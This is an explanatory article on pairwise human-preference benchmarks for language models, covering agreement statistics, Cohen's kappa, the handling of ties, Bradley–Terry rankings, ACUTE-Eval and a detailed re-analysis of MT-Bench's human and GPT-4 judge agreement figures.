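# Pairwise human-preference benchmarks for multi-turn and open-ended language model responses

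## What a pairwise preference benchmark is and how agreement is counted

A pairwise preference benchmark is a collection of judgements about the output of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each judgement records which of two answers to the same request, or which of two whole conversations, a rater preferred. Researchers and companies use these benchmarks to rank models and to test whether an LLM can replace human raters, whose judgements are slow and expensive to collect. An LLM that does the rating is called an LLM judge.

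The method exists because many requests are open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers and no single correct one. A program cannot mark these against an answer key as it would a multiple-choice exam. One example is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, a task used in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that started most later research on LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues also pointed out that exam scores can miss what users care about. People strongly preferred chat-tuned models to the base models they were built from, even though the tuned models did not always do better on standard knowledge tests.

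### One item and its parts

An item consists of a prompt or conversation, two responses, a label, and the rater who gave the label. One prompt that Zheng and colleagues showed their raters asks for four catchy, scientifically accurate headlines about a discovery in renewable bio-energy, and for careful treatment of the ethical dilemmas of bio-energy. One response offers headlines that mention ethics, while the other promises power for cities and hope for the planet but leaves the ethics out. The rater reads both without knowing which model wrote which, then picks the better one or a tie. That choice, for example "first response better", is the item's pairwise preference label.

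Some items are multi-turn, meaning the user and the model have more than one exchange and later answers depend on earlier ones. In the second turn of the Hawaii task, the user asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A rater comparing two models on both turns reads four answers, and a weak first answer can make the second worse.

### Why raters compare instead of scoring

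Comparing two answers is easier for a rater than scoring each one. To give an answer seven out of ten, a rater needs some idea of what a seven is, and two raters' sevens mean the same thing only if they share that idea. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models and vote between them. They chose voting because they could not expect so many users to follow one grading rubric. Zheng and colleagues warned that when a model gives single scores, the scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift if the judge model changes.

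A pairwise vote does not record how much better one response was, so a narrow preference and a strong one count the same. Nor does it record whether either response was good, which is one reason to offer a button like Chatbot Arena's "both are bad". It gives one overall verdict rather than separate ratings for accuracy, relevance and creativity. The work also grows quickly with the number of models, since six models make 15 pairs and fifty make 1,225.

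Giving raters more answer options preserves some of the information that a simple choice between A and B loses. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers had five options, from "A clearly better" through a tie to "B clearly better". They compared each pair twice, once on how well the texts followed their instructions and once on overall quality as creative writing. An LLM judge picked the same side as the reviewer on 63.3% of pairs for instruction-following and 40.0% for overall quality. That difference is only seven of 30 pairs, each rated by one reviewer, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, "better" can evidently mean different things, and raters' answers depend on which meaning the benchmark's wording specifies.

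It is less clear that LLM judges, too, should compare replies rather than score them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judge models agreed on which of two replies was better in 87.7% of cases when they compared each reply with a human reference, and in 74.6% when they scored the replies separately. The comparisons were also closer to the majority view of human raters. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which covers judgements of web development work, likewise found comparison consistently better than grading one answer at a time. But *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted judges' separate scores into pairwise verdicts on the same pairs and found no significant difference between the two methods.

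*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) found that most LLM judges ranked whole models better when they gave each answer a number or a verbal grade than when they compared answers. But the comparisons set every model against one fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4, so the result applies more to that simplified design than to comparison in general. In *MENLO* (2025), judges graded more reliably when they saw both responses at once, even though they had a detailed rubric that in principle makes single scores sufficient. Seeing a rival answer seems to help even when the judge's task is to give scores, and may be what makes comparison useful.

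### The choices every benchmark makes

Benchmark designers must choose the source of the prompts, the models that answer them, the raters, the options raters can select, and the number of raters per pair. Each choice affects the agreement figures that readers later compare across benchmarks.

Benchmark designers can write the prompts themselves, as Zheng and colleagues did for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Every model then faces the same questions and anyone can repeat the test, but the set contains only what its designers thought worth asking. Chatbot Arena uses whatever prompts its visitors type. These are closer to real use, but nobody controls how hard or clear they are.

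The choice of models affects how often judges agree. Raters find it easy to choose between a strong model and a weak one, but reasonable people disagree when two models are nearly equal. Chiang and colleagues steered votes towards closely matched models because their ranking is the most uncertain. This is sensible for ranking, but it means the data includes many comparisons on which any judge, human or machine, will often disagree with the recorded vote.

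Labellers may be paid graduate students, anonymous website visitors, or native speakers of a particular language. Their instructions range from a page of criteria to a simple request to pick the response they prefer. Only some benchmarks let them choose a tie.

With a fixed budget, collecting one vote per pair allows the most pairs to be labeled, which suits ranking, but it makes it impossible to measure how often two people would have agreed. Han and Kim (2026) faced this problem in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* when they had LLM judges re-judge Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with a single human vote. Where three of the judges all gave a clear verdict, all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% that independent errors would produce. A single vote per comparison is not enough to tell whether the judges share a bias or the voter picked the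 response that most readers would have rejected.

### Agreement rate, chance agreement and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. When there are many raters, Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one of each kind, agree on a randomly chosen question. Under this definition, "GPT-4 agrees with humans" means that GPT-4 agrees with a randomly chosen person rather than with the majority.

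A percentage of this kind needs a baseline. Two raters who guess evenly between two buttons will agree half the time. With a third button for ties, they will agree a third of the time. This is chance agreement, and Cohen's kappa is the usual way to correct for it:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each label 100 pairs, choosing either "left" or "right" for each pair, and they agree on 80. Each chose "left" 50 times, so if their choices were independent, we would expect both to choose "left" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both to choose "right" on another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Kappa is the agreement they reached above chance, as a fraction of the most they could have reached, which here is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

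The same 80% can mean something else entirely:

| Invented case, 100 pairs | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, both raters use each equally | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Three buttons, both raters use each equally | 80% | 33% | 0.70 |
| Two buttons, both raters choose "left" 90 times | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, the raters both choose "left" on 80 pairs and never agree on "right". This could happen if a much stronger model were always on the left. A judge that always chose "left" without reading the responses would reach 90% agreement with this person but have a kappa of zero. Randomizing which side each model's response appears on removes this problem.

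Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater used each button. This assumes that raters who felt unsure picked at random in those proportions, which few people do. The labels often attached to kappa values, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, come from a 1977 proposal based on personal opinion. For scales with ordered buttons, a weighted version of kappa counts it as a smaller disagreement when one rater chooses "clearly better" and another "slightly better" for the same response than when they prefer different responses.

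Ties cause more confusion than chance does because they can mean different things for people and LLM judges. A person's tie usually means that the two responses seemed equally good. An LLM judge may favour a response because it appears first or second, which is called position bias. To cancel this bias, researchers commonly ask the judge twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, so a judge's tie may mean only that its verdict changed with the order.

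Many papers therefore report agreement with ties left out, which raises the figure. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), agreement between an LLM judge and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese had a kappa of 0.63 to 0.66 over all verdicts. When neither the judge nor the speakers called a tie, they agreed on the better response 88% to 93% of the time. In *WebDevJudge*, agreement rose for every judge once ties were removed. The higher figure is fair but narrower, since it doesn't measure whether a judge recognises that two responses are equally good.

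Mixing figures that leave out ties with figures that include them can mislead even careful readers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement was far above kappa for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, matched the human label 84.9% of the time with a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance alone does not explain it. Agreement of 84.9% gives a kappa of about 0.77 if chance agreement is one third, and about 0.70 if it is one half. Their percentage leaves out the items that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them, so ties probably account for a good part of the gap.

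Agreement also depends on which expert judgments are used as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites one judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

### Three people vote A, A, B

A judge should not be expected to reach 100% agreement, because people disagree with one another. The usual reference is the human ceiling, which is how well one human rater agrees with the others on the same items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives a typical example. Five experts labelled the same items, which gave one kappa for each of the ten pairs of experts. The paper compares the judge's kappa with the range of those ten, on the principle that a judge is reliable when it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

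An LLM judge can agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other, so human-human agreement is not a ceiling on a judge's score. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people compare the same two responses. Two vote A and one votes B. Of the three possible pairs of people, only the two A voters agree, so human-human agreement on this item is 1/3. An LLM judge that votes A, as the majority did, agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with humans is 2/3, twice the human-human figure.

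A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even when most people prefer the same response. Suppose 80% of people prefer the same response in each comparison. Two people drawn at random agree when both choose the popular response or both choose the unpopular one, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that always chooses the popular response agrees with a random person 80% of the time. This is the highest rate any judge can reach on these comparisons, and it is 12 points above the "ceiling" set by agreement between people. So GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on untied MT-Bench votes, compared with 81% between people, does not show that GPT-4 is the better judge.

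A judge that reliably predicts the popular choice is steadier than a single human rater because its verdicts are less affected by individual taste and inattention. That can be useful, but predicting the popular choice is a different skill from noticing something in the responses that the human raters missed.

The comparison becomes more lopsided when researchers merge several raters' votes into one pooled label. If the votes are A, A, B, the pooled label is A, and a judge that picks A now gets full marks even though the raters disagreed. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in ratings of software, where judges are scored against a smoothed target and people against each other's noisy scores. They hold out one human at a time and score that person against the rest of the panel, much as they score the judge.

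### From votes to a ranking

To rank models, one could simply count wins, but a model that had met mostly weak opponents would then look strong. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving every model a single strength score and tying the scores to the chance of winning. If one model has score x and another has score y, the first beats the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.4 raises the higher-scoring model's chance to about 60%. Leads add up, so if one model leads a second by 0.4 and the second leads a third by 0.4, the first should beat the third about 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Because only differences between scores matter, Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero.

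This basic form cannot represent ties, and Han and Kim count a tie as half a win for each model. The basic form also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so no set of scores can reproduce a pattern in which raters tend to prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1.

One odd vote among thousands has little effect on a ranking of models, but a test of an LLM judge treats each vote as the correct answer, so the judge is marked wrong when it disagrees with an odd vote. Researchers can test a judge at two levels. Item-level agreement is agreement on single comparisons. Ranking-level agreement is agreement on the order of the models, which researchers check by building one ranking from the judge's verdicts and another from the human votes, then comparing the two. The common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order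 minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Gera and colleagues call item-level agreement "instance-level" and ranking-level agreement "system-level".

A judge can often disagree with people on individual comparisons and still rank the models much as they do. Han and Kim had five LLM judges label 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, which form 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an item-level kappa of only 0.27 with the human votes, but its ranking had a tau of 0.89, with two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, had a kappa of 0.20 and got six pairs wrong. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off, had a kappa of 0.05 and got 15 wrong. The kappas slightly understate agreement, because Han and Kim removed the comparisons that people called a tie but still let the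 judges declare ties, which always counted as disagreements.

A judge's errors largely cancel out in the ranking when they are spread evenly over the models. But a judge that makes few errors overall will still rank a model too high if most of those errors favour it. Gera and colleagues therefore treat bias towards particular models as a separate property of a judge.

The effect of a judge's disagreement with the human vote also depends on how close the two models are in strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, the human vote between two nearly equal models is close to random, so a judge's disagreement with it does little harm to the ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all matched the human choice on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they got wrong. The judges whose errors fell on pairs far apart in strength recovered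 a clearly worse ranking than those whose errors were spread evenly. Brocai and Becker conclude that researchers should test a judge on the ranking it produces wherever they can.

They acknowledge that this advice has a limit, because close pairs matter more when the models on a leaderboard are all of similar strength. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the models being compared performed alike.

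## ACUTE-Eval: comparing whole dialogues or single turns

The practice of comparing whole conversations in pairs goes back to ACUTE-Eval, a procedure from before ChatGPT, when chatbots mostly made small talk. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) designed it at Facebook AI Research to replace two methods they considered seriously flawed.

One method was the single-turn A/B test, in which a rater reads a conversation, usually between two people, and picks the better of two candidate next replies, one from each model. The test is quick and cheap, and its results don't depend on whether the rater is generous or strict. But each model writes only one reply, so the test can't detect repetition across messages, such as asking about pets in every second message. Such repetition mattered a great deal at the time. When Abigail See and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, stopped their chatbot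 from repeating itself across messages, its ratings rose on every quality they measured.

The other method was to have a rater chat with a model and then give it a Likert score, a rating on a short numbered scale such as 1 to 4. This can expose repetition, but some raters score more generously than others, and the first chatbot a rater tries affects their scores for later ones. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and researchers must collect new ratings of the old models whenever they test a new one.

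See and colleagues had already encountered the limits of such scores when they built chatbots that used rarer words. They expected people to find these chatbots more interesting, but the ratings showed no clear gain. They then showed crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, two finished conversations and asked which chatbot was more interesting. Crowdworkers chose the three versions tested over the original in 84%, 76% and 56% of roughly 300 judgements each. See and colleagues suspected that the earlier raters had scored the assigned small talk, which had limited potential to be interesting, rather than the chatbot. ACUTE-Eval developed this side test into a general method.

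### How ACUTE-Eval works

The researchers first collect conversations between each model and people, typically about 100 per model. A new rater then sees two of these conversations side by side, one from each model. The models' messages are in color and their human partners' are in gray, because the rater should judge only the models. The rater answers one question, such as which speaker sounds more human, and must choose one of the two, with no option for a tie.

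Li and colleagues limited how many pairs of conversations each worker could judge and showed no pair twice. Each worker's first pair was a check that set a conversation between two people against one with a weak chatbot. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who preferred the chatbot or never gave a reason for a choice.

They also tested 13 wordings of the question, covering how engaging, interesting, human and knowledgeable a speaker was. About 20 raters answered each wording for a single hand-picked pair, in which a person was clearly better than a repetitive chatbot. The measure was the share of raters who gave the most popular answer:

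| Quality | Wordings tested | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 3 | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Interesting | 4 | 69.6% | 86.7% |
| Human | 3 | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Knowledgeable | 3 | 85.0% | 100% |

The question "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" did worst. The best wording for interest asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to name the interesting one. For engagingness, the best wording was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which later studies reused.

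These shares are higher than the rates at which two raters would agree. If 69.6% of raters choose the same answer, two raters drawn at random agree only about 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. The samples are also small. With 20 raters, each person accounts for five percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst wordings for interest is only three or four people. The test shows that wording probably matters, but it is weak evidence for any particular wording. Li and colleagues add that raters can agree on an answer without understanding the question as the researcher intended.

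### Letting a model talk to itself

Collecting conversations with people is slow, so Li and colleagues also tried self-chats, in which a model plays both sides and people only do the judging. They compared seven chatbots and human speakers on PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers get to know each other while playing invented characters. The ranking from self-chats matched the ranking from chats with people, with one exception. A model from Hugging Face won 55% of comparisons against a simple baseline when both had talked to people, but only 26% when each had talked to itself. Its self-chats quickly broke down, a fault that had not shown up in its chats with people.

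Li and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that ACUTE-Eval is more sensitive than Likert scores, meaning that it more often finds a statistically significant difference between two models. For interestingness and humanness, Likert scores from earlier papers covered three pairs of models. ACUTE-Eval found a significant difference in all three, and the Likert scores in two. For engagingness, the Likert scores covered nine pairs and found a significant difference in five. ACUTE-Eval found one in all nine with self-chats but in only three with human conversations. Some of the extra sensitivity therefore came from self-chats, and the Hugging Face model shows that users may not notice a difference found between self-chats.

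Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) used self-chats more cautiously in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the paper on BlenderBot, a later Facebook chatbot. They used self-chats to choose between settings, with about 140 judgements per pair, and kept conversations with people for the final candidates. They could also use ACUTE-Eval to compare BlenderBot with Meena, a Google chatbot that outsiders could not run, because Google had published some of Meena's conversations. Raters found BlenderBot more engaging in 75% of comparisons. However, the two sets of conversations differed somewhat, because Meena's partners were company employees who knew which model they were talking to, and Google had held back some toxic conversations.

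In the same paper, raters preferred BlenderBot's conversations to those between two humans 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues did not believe it was nearly that good. In 100 conversations, it had written "do you have" 110 times, while people wrote it six times in the same number of messages. A rater who reads one conversation of about 14 messages per model cannot see that the model asks everybody the same things, so ACUTE-Eval can catch repetition within a conversation but not across conversations. Much longer conversations might help, but Roller and colleagues doubted that someone who had not taken part could judge so much text.

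### Five methods on the same models

Two of ACUTE-Eval's three authors later co-wrote *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), which compared five evaluation methods. Two were ACUTE-Eval with human conversations and ACUTE-Eval with self-chats. In the third, pairwise per-turn comparison, a crowdworker chats and chooses between two models' replies after every message, and the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation. In the other two, the worker talks to a single model, marking each reply as good or not in one method and scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end in the other.

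The study paired the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three models that each differed from it in one respect. One had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had learned from Reddit discussions but had no further training on dialogue. For each pair and question, per-turn comparison yielded an average of 231 ratings, from about 39 conversations, and whole-dialogue comparison yielded an average of 324. Each set of ratings took about six hours of work. The single-model methods yielded an average of 411 ratings of replies and 68 of whole conversations.

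The table shows how often the full BlenderBot won when raters were asked which model they would prefer for a long conversation. For the single-model methods, Smith and colleagues calculated how often the full BlenderBot's scores would beat the other model's.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, per turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
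| Pairwise, whole dialogues with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise, whole self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single model, per turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single model, whole dialogue | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Both kinds of pairwise comparison picked up the difference in length, which is easier to see side by side than when looking at one model. Per-turn comparison was best at detecting the lack of dialogue training. Smith and colleagues suggest that a reply that makes little sense is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. On the question of which model sounded more human, the per-turn figure was 93%, compared with 54% for whole dialogues with people.

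The difference in size was the hardest to detect, and the final score for a single model detected it slightly better than the other methods. But that method may not have been more accurate, because Smith and colleagues expected the full BlenderBot to be the best model and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of better measurement. In earlier self-chat tests by Roller and colleagues, the larger model beat the smaller one only 57% to 43%, which was not statistically significant. If people barely notice the difference, a win rate near 50% is accurate.

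The per-turn percentages also depend partly on how Smith and colleagues calculated them. They left out the opening replies and counted each conversation as a win for the model that won more turns, because this separated the models most. If every turn counts equally, the 93% falls to 80% and the 74% to 63%. Choosing one winner per conversation also made the pairwise results vary more between batches of ratings.

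Per-turn ratings do reveal patterns that a single final rating does not. The larger BlenderBot won only 26% of first replies against the smaller one, apparently because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Final scores followed the ratings of later replies more closely than those of earlier ones, so raters may give too much weight to how a conversation ends.

Smith and colleagues concluded that no method was best in every case. They suggested per-turn comparison when one model's replies fit the conversation noticeably worse, and whole-dialogue comparison when differences are subtle or build up over several turns, but warned that three pairs of models are too few to establish this as a rule. Mixing the two kinds of pairwise rating was a reasonable compromise, but it did not always beat the best single method.

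Other researchers obtained worse results from whole-dialogue comparison. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested four chatbots, which form six pairs, on eight qualities. Rating whole conversations from 1 to 5 revealed significant differences in one to three of the six pairs, depending on the quality, while side-by-side comparison revealed them in none to two. The study had only 32 comparisons per pair of chatbots, far fewer than Smith and colleagues, and its conversations were about twice as long as BlenderBot's. A follow-up with four groups of raters, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), found that the measured gaps between chatbots changed less from group to group with scores than with pairwise choices. One group had only three people, but together the two studies cast doubt on the idea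 that comparison is always more reliable than scoring.

### Shared messages or separate conversations

ACUTE-Eval lets each conversation run its own course, as it would in ordinary use, rather than giving both models the same user messages. The comparison therefore reflects how a model's good questions and confusing answers affect later turns. But the two conversations may differ in topic and human partner, and either difference can sway the rater. Like other odd votes, votes swayed this way matter less for ranking models than for testing an LLM judge.

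Later benchmarks often give both models the same user messages. MT-Bench fixes its second question before either model answers the first. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, which sends each message a person types to both models.

Messages written in advance can stop making sense when a system's answers differ from the ones they were written to follow. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, studied systems that answer a series of questions about a text. The questions came from conversations between two people, and 23% of them became invalid once a system's own answers replaced the original ones. In one case, the first question asked for a band's first song and the next was "How did it fare?", but the system had not named a song. Better models would avoid many of these failures, but not all. The largest group of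 invalid questions referred to something no longer in the conversation, and 37% of these followed an answer that was correct but different from the original, as answers to open-ended questions often are.

Pairwise per-turn comparison is a compromise. Both models always reply to the same conversation, and the user can react to what was said, but that conversation mixes the two models' replies. Each model has to continue from the other model's reply whenever the rater preferred it, so its own tendencies, such as repetition, are less likely to show.

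Another option is to replace the person with a program that reacts to each model but follows a plan. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user whose plan controls which facts it reveals and when, while its wording depends on the model's replies. Chen, Li and colleagues found that without a plan, a simulated user could drift from its role or reveal facts too early. To test how well simulated users stand in for people, *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) checked them against 909 conversations between people and models about maths tutoring and writing documents. Ratings based on the best simulated users had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order.

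## MT-Bench: eighty two-turn questions judged by graduate students

Zheng and colleagues created MT-Bench to test whether a language model could take over the judging that ACUTE-Eval gave to crowdworkers. They had six models answer the same 80 questions, asked people to compare the answers in pairs, and gave the same pairs to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Later papers still evaluate LLM judges against the 2023 agreement rates, so it matters how people judged the pairs and which comparisons the rates cover.

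### The questions and the six models

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions by hand for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information from a text, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. They chose common uses of chatbots and tried to make the questions hard enough to distinguish between models. Each question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer.

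One mathematics question defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The follow-up asks for a value of x at which f(x) is zero. Since f(2) is zero, a model that answers the first part correctly already has the answer to the second, while a model that gets the first part wrong has to solve a cubic equation. Questions like this have one right answer, so MT-Bench only partly tests open-ended responses.

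The six models were very unequal. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were commercial chatbots. LLaMA-13B was a base model that had not been trained as a chatbot. University researchers had built the chatbots Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B from LLaMA, and Zheng and colleagues were the ones who built Vicuna.

GPT-4, not human voters, assigns the "MT-Bench score" that appears on leaderboards. It grades each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rival answer, and the score is the average over all 160 answers. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39, Alpaca-13B 4.53 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. LMSYS, the research group behind MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, added the score to its public ranking of models in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023).

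### How people voted

Fifteen pairs of models and 80 questions of two turns each gave 2,400 possible comparisons. GPT-4 judged all of them, and people judged a random subset. The 58 raters were mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and each judged at least 20 questions. A rater saw two anonymous models' answers to the first turn, voted, and then did the same for the second turn. For some questions, including those on mathematics and reasoning, the rater could also see a reference solution.

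LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) later described the raters as having expertise in the topic of each question. This is hard to reconcile with random assignment, although raters could skip up to five questions if they did not feel confident.

Raters earned $20 for 20 questions, which Zheng and colleagues put at about $35 an hour. At that rate, 20 questions took about 34 minutes, leaving less than two minutes per question to read four answers and vote twice. That is enough time to notice that an answer rambles or ignores the request, but probably not enough to check a proof or run a program.

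The raters' instructions closely followed GPT-4's prompt. Both listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and both included a warning against being swayed by the length or order of the responses. Raters were also asked to use the tie button sparingly, while the published GPT-4 prompt simply offered a tie as an option.

After voting, raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its written judgment and could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep their vote, or call it reasonable and ask to change their vote. They found the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

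Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the published labels are the original votes or the changed ones, and LMSYS's release note does not make it clear either. GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of first-turn comparisons when ties count, but if 34% of disagreements had turned into agreements before that calculation, the original rate would have been only about 48%. Agreement between people would also have been lower originally, because two raters who both switch to GPT-4's verdict then agree with each other.

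Even if the labels are the original votes, they may not be fully independent of GPT-4. Each rater judged at least 20 questions and read GPT-4's reasoning after every disagreement, so some may have adopted its standards in later votes.

The published data also seem to include votes from people who worked on the paper. The release has 3,355 votes, and the paper's tables list 2,668 by the recruited raters and 686 by Zheng and colleagues, a total of 3,354. If these are the same votes, the benchmark's creators supplied about a fifth of the labels. They agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of untied first-turn comparisons, compared with 85% for the recruited raters, so agreement recalculated from the release should be slightly higher than the published figure.

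### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. They calculated agreement over all verdicts and again over only the comparisons where neither judge had called a tie. The table leaves out the researchers' own votes. The numbers in brackets are counts of verdict pairs.

| First turn | All verdicts | Ties left out | Share of verdict pairs kept |
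|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing answers, with people | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) | 64% |
| GPT-4 scoring answers separately, with people | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) | 58% |
| Claude-v1 comparing answers, with people | 54% (1,341) | 85% (648) | 48% |
| People with each other | 63% (721) | 81% (479) | 66% |

| Second turn | All verdicts | Ties left out | Share of verdict pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
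| GPT-4 comparing answers, with people | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) | 65% |
| GPT-4 scoring answers separately, with people | 59% (1,285) | 84% (776) | 60% |
| People with each other | 67% (707) | 82% (474) | 67% |

The well-known 85% therefore covers less than two-thirds of the comparisons. Leaving out ties removes 484 of the 1,343 first-turn pairs of verdicts, the ones on which GPT-4 and people agreed least. The percentages imply that both called a tie on about 155 of the 484, and only one did on the rest. GPT-4 and a human rater chose opposite winners on only about 10% of all first-turn comparisons, so most of their disagreements were over whether there was a winner. People also often disagreed with each other about ties. When at least one of two raters called a tie, both did only about 27% of the time.

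Some of the rise from 66% to 85% comes from the higher chance agreement with two options. If raters guessed evenly between the options, the chance-corrected values would be:

with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.49

without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The corrected value still rises by 0.21, so the remaining comparisons are easier as well as less affected by chance. Raters did not use the three buttons evenly. The counts for pairs of people suggest they called a tie about a fifth of the time, but accounting for this changes the first value very little.

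The agreement figure without ties can be misleading, as it is for Claude-v1. Claude-v1 agreed with people on only 54% of all verdicts, 12 points less than GPT-4, but both judges reach 85% when ties are excluded. Claude-v1 often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and each conflict was counted as a tie. Its 85% therefore covers only the 48% of cases in which both Claude-v1 and the human rater chose a winner. Zheng and colleagues noticed the same pattern on Chatbot Arena and concluded that weaker judges also do well when they give a clear verdict. But such a judge is much less useful than the 85% suggests to someone who needs a verdict on every comparison, because it gives a usable one only about half the time.

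Agreement also depended heavily on which models were compared. When Zheng and colleagues calculated it separately for each pair of models, excluding ties, it rose from 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The overall 85% is an average over the benchmark's 15 model pairs. Five of them include LLaMA-13B, which won between 2% and 15% of its comparisons, depending on the category. Adding another weak model would raise the average without any improvement in the judge.

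### Does GPT-4 match human raters?

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. The tables support this for the six models in the benchmark. The gap between 85% and 81% could be chance. With 859 and 479 pairs of verdicts, its margin of error is about four points either way, and probably more because each rater cast many of the votes. On the second turn, with ties counted, people agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them.

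The paper also makes the stronger claim that GPT-4's judgments closely align with the majority of humans. Testing this requires several votes per comparison, which MT-Bench rarely has. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) took the majority vote for each question, turn and pair of models in the released data and obtained 2,396 results, with an average of about 1.4 votes each. They may have counted some pairs twice, once in each order, which would make the true average somewhat higher. But Zheng and colleagues' tables list only 1,343 votes from recruited raters for 821 first-turn comparisons, so the "majority" must have been a single person's vote in at least 299 of them, more than a third.

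This explains why measuring GPT-4's agreement with the human majority instead of individual raters made almost no difference. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 67% of all comparisons and with individual raters on 66%. With ties excluded, both figures were 85%. If most comparisons had five or ten votes, a judge that follows the popular view should agree with the majority noticeably more often than with an individual rater.

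Zheng and colleagues give the agreement between individual raters and the human majority as an upper bound on GPT-4's score. This bound adds almost no information to the human–human agreement rate and can be calculated from it, because each rater's own vote is part of the majority. Without ties, the bound was 90% on the first turn, five points above GPT-4's score. Suppose a comparison has two votes. If they match, both raters agree with the majority, and if they differ, there is no majority and each rater gets half credit. Two people who agree 81% of the time therefore score 0.81 + 0.19/2, or about 90%, against their own majority. The same calculation comes within a point of the paper's other three figures: 81% for the first turn with ties, and 83% and 91% for the second turn with and without them.

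The 81% agreement between people is consistent with a range of maximum scores for a judge tested against new raters, whose votes had not helped to form the majority. If people were evenly split on 38% of comparisons and unanimous on the rest, no judge could agree with a random person more than 81% of the time. If they split about 89 to 11 on every comparison, a judge that always chose the popular answer would reach 89%. GPT-4's 85% falls between these limits. It could be close to the best possible score or several points below it, and one or two votes per comparison are too few to tell which.

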